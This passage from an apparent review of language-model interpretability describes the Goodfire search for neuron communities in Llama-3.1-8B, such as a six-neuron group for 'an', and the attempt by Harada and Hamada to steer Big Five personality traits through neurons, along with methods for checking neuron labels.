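Goodfire researchers published such interventions in November 2026. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of ordinary neurons that do the same job in many texts. They didn't specify the jobs in advance. The search has four steps:

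1. For each of ten million text excerpts, estimate how much each neuron influences the predicted next token. The estimate is |h × g|, where h is the neuron's value and g is how fast the log-probability of that token changes with h.
2. Keep the five most influential neurons in each layer, and connect pairs of neurons that occur together much more often than their individual frequencies would suggest.
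3. Split the resulting network into groups, or "communities", of closely connected neurons.
4. Test the groups on another ten million excerpts by setting neurons to zero.

A group passes if removing it changes the prediction a lot, while keeping it and removing nearly all other neurons in the same feed-forward layers changes the prediction little. Removing those layers' neurons along with the group must also change the prediction a lot, since otherwise the layers would not have mattered. (A few neurons that are influential almost everywhere always stay on.)

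Shilov and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are equal. If the model was certain of a token and now gives it a probability p, the divergence is −log p. In that case, a divergence of 0.7, their minimum for a large change, means the token's probability fell from 100% to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2, their maximum for a small change, means it fell to about 82%.

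Six neurons in six layers make the model choose words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing them typically gave a divergence of 4.99. In one example, the model continued "play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a divergence of 0.053.

Anyone who tested this group by switching off one neuron at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of the neurons mattered. On 100 excerpts, keeping only the strongest neuron recovered most of the effect, but removing it from the full group changed almost nothing because the others compensated. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

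The search found thousands of groups, but they explain at least one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of the test excerpts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Explanations cover at least twelve layers in 3.3% of the excerpts. These figures are compatible with the 90%, because having a recognisable job is a much weaker requirement than accounting for a prediction, so a catalogue of readable neurons can still leave much of the output unexplained. The true share of predictions with such an explanation may be higher, because the search examined only the last position of each excerpt and can miss groups.

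The groups also do different things from CB-LLM's concept neurons. A language model sorted the groups found at one setting by function. Of these, 42% dealt with common phrases such as "each other", 20% suppressed particular tokens, and 9% dealt with topics such as football. The topic groups accounted for only 3% of the excerpts that the sorted groups explained. Since a single setting explained at most 5.7% of all excerpts, topic groups explained fewer than 2 in 1,000. Part of the reason may be that a topic alone seldom determines the next word, whereas "an" rules out every word that begins with a consonant sound.

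Shilov and colleagues also describe a second Goodfire study, in which Tigges and colleagues found concise descriptions that predict when neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are strongly active. Predicting activity is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right, but the result does not cover weaker activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are still mixed. All of this evidence comes from Goodfire, so tests by other groups would be useful.

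### Personality neurons

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tested whether neurons that detect a concept can also control it. The concepts were the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each statement describes.

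Neurons for extraversion were found by ranking the statements according to how strongly each neuron responded to them. A neuron got a perfect score if every statement about extraversion ranked above all the others. The highest-scoring neurons for different traits overlapped much less than random sets of neurons would.

They then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it described another. For example, they raised the extraversion neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about extraversion, and lowered the neurons for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements. These values, unlike CB-LLM's setting of 100, stay within the range that real inputs produce, at least for each neuron separately.

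They recorded the reading of a linear probe on the hidden state and the trait name that the model wrote.

| | Internal reading | Written trait name |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | Top 30% of layer 16 | Top 30% of the whole model |
| Success | Over 80% for some traits | Up to roughly 50%, for extraversion |
| Switches to a trait that was neither true nor intended | Few | About as common as successes for agreeableness and negative emotionality |

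The researchers had difficulty inducing conscientiousness and open-mindedness in the written answers. When they aimed for a trait other than extraversion, the model often answered "extraversion", and the neurons for extraversion also overlapped more with those for other traits.

Harada and Hamada changed different amounts of the model in the two columns, but they also tested the written answer after changing only layer 16. Success was then close to zero, even though changing the same layer gave them strong control over the internal reading. They suggest that the rest of the model counteracts the change.

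"Written answer" here means one label chosen from five, and the intervention was applied only at the first generated token. The researchers did not make the chatbot more outgoing in conversation or measure personality in free text. Choosing among five labels should be easier than writing in a given style, so the weak results are discouraging for harder tasks.

This control is also imprecise and involves many neurons. Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward networks, so the top 30% is nearly 138,000. Five sets of that size must overlap, because together they would amount to 150% of those neurons. Harada and Hamada found little overlap when they compared the top 10%, but they intervened on three times as many. Many of these neurons may respond only slightly more to one trait than to the others.

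Harada and Hamada chose neurons by how well they detect a trait, which could also explain part of the failure. AxBench had already found that sparse-autoencoder features chosen this way don't steer any better. Harada and Hamada could instead have ranked the neurons by their effect on the written answer for half of the statements, then tested them on the other half.

### Checking a name given after training

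With 60 statements and hundreds of thousands of neurons, some neurons will look selective by chance. Wilam describes a check for this kind of problem, designed for neurons that respond to parts of computer programs. He shuffles the labels of the texts, repeats the whole calculation, and interprets the neurons only if the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. He also draws a second set of texts from the same source to see whether the same neurons rank highest. Doing this for the personality neurons would require writing new statements about the same five traits.

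Training with labels makes it easier to check whether a neuron matches its name. The label "sport" exists before the neuron does, so a researcher can't adjust the name to fit what the neuron learned, and there is already a test set with correct answers. The neuron can still learn something else, such as sport mixed with gender, but anyone can compare it with its intended meaning. The TopK neuron called "work" has no intended meaning, so if steering with it produces text about engines, we can't tell whether steering failed or the name was wrong.

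A model trained with concept labels has named controls only for the concepts on its list. Even Steerling-8B's list probably has no entry for "a word starting with a vowel is due", a concept for which Llama 3.1 learned six neurons without labels. Steerling-8B also has unknown concepts, which cover what its list leaves out, but researchers have to work out what these mean, as they do for unlabelled neurons in any other model.

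People can therefore combine the two approaches in one model by labeling the concepts they expect to use as controls and naming the rest later. The naming would be a large task. If someone named all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B with 90% accuracy, about 46,000 names would be wrong, which is more than the number of named concepts in Steerling-8B. A user who wants to control only one topic would do better to test the few neurons involved, by turning them up and down in many different texts and having people who don't know the setting judge the results.
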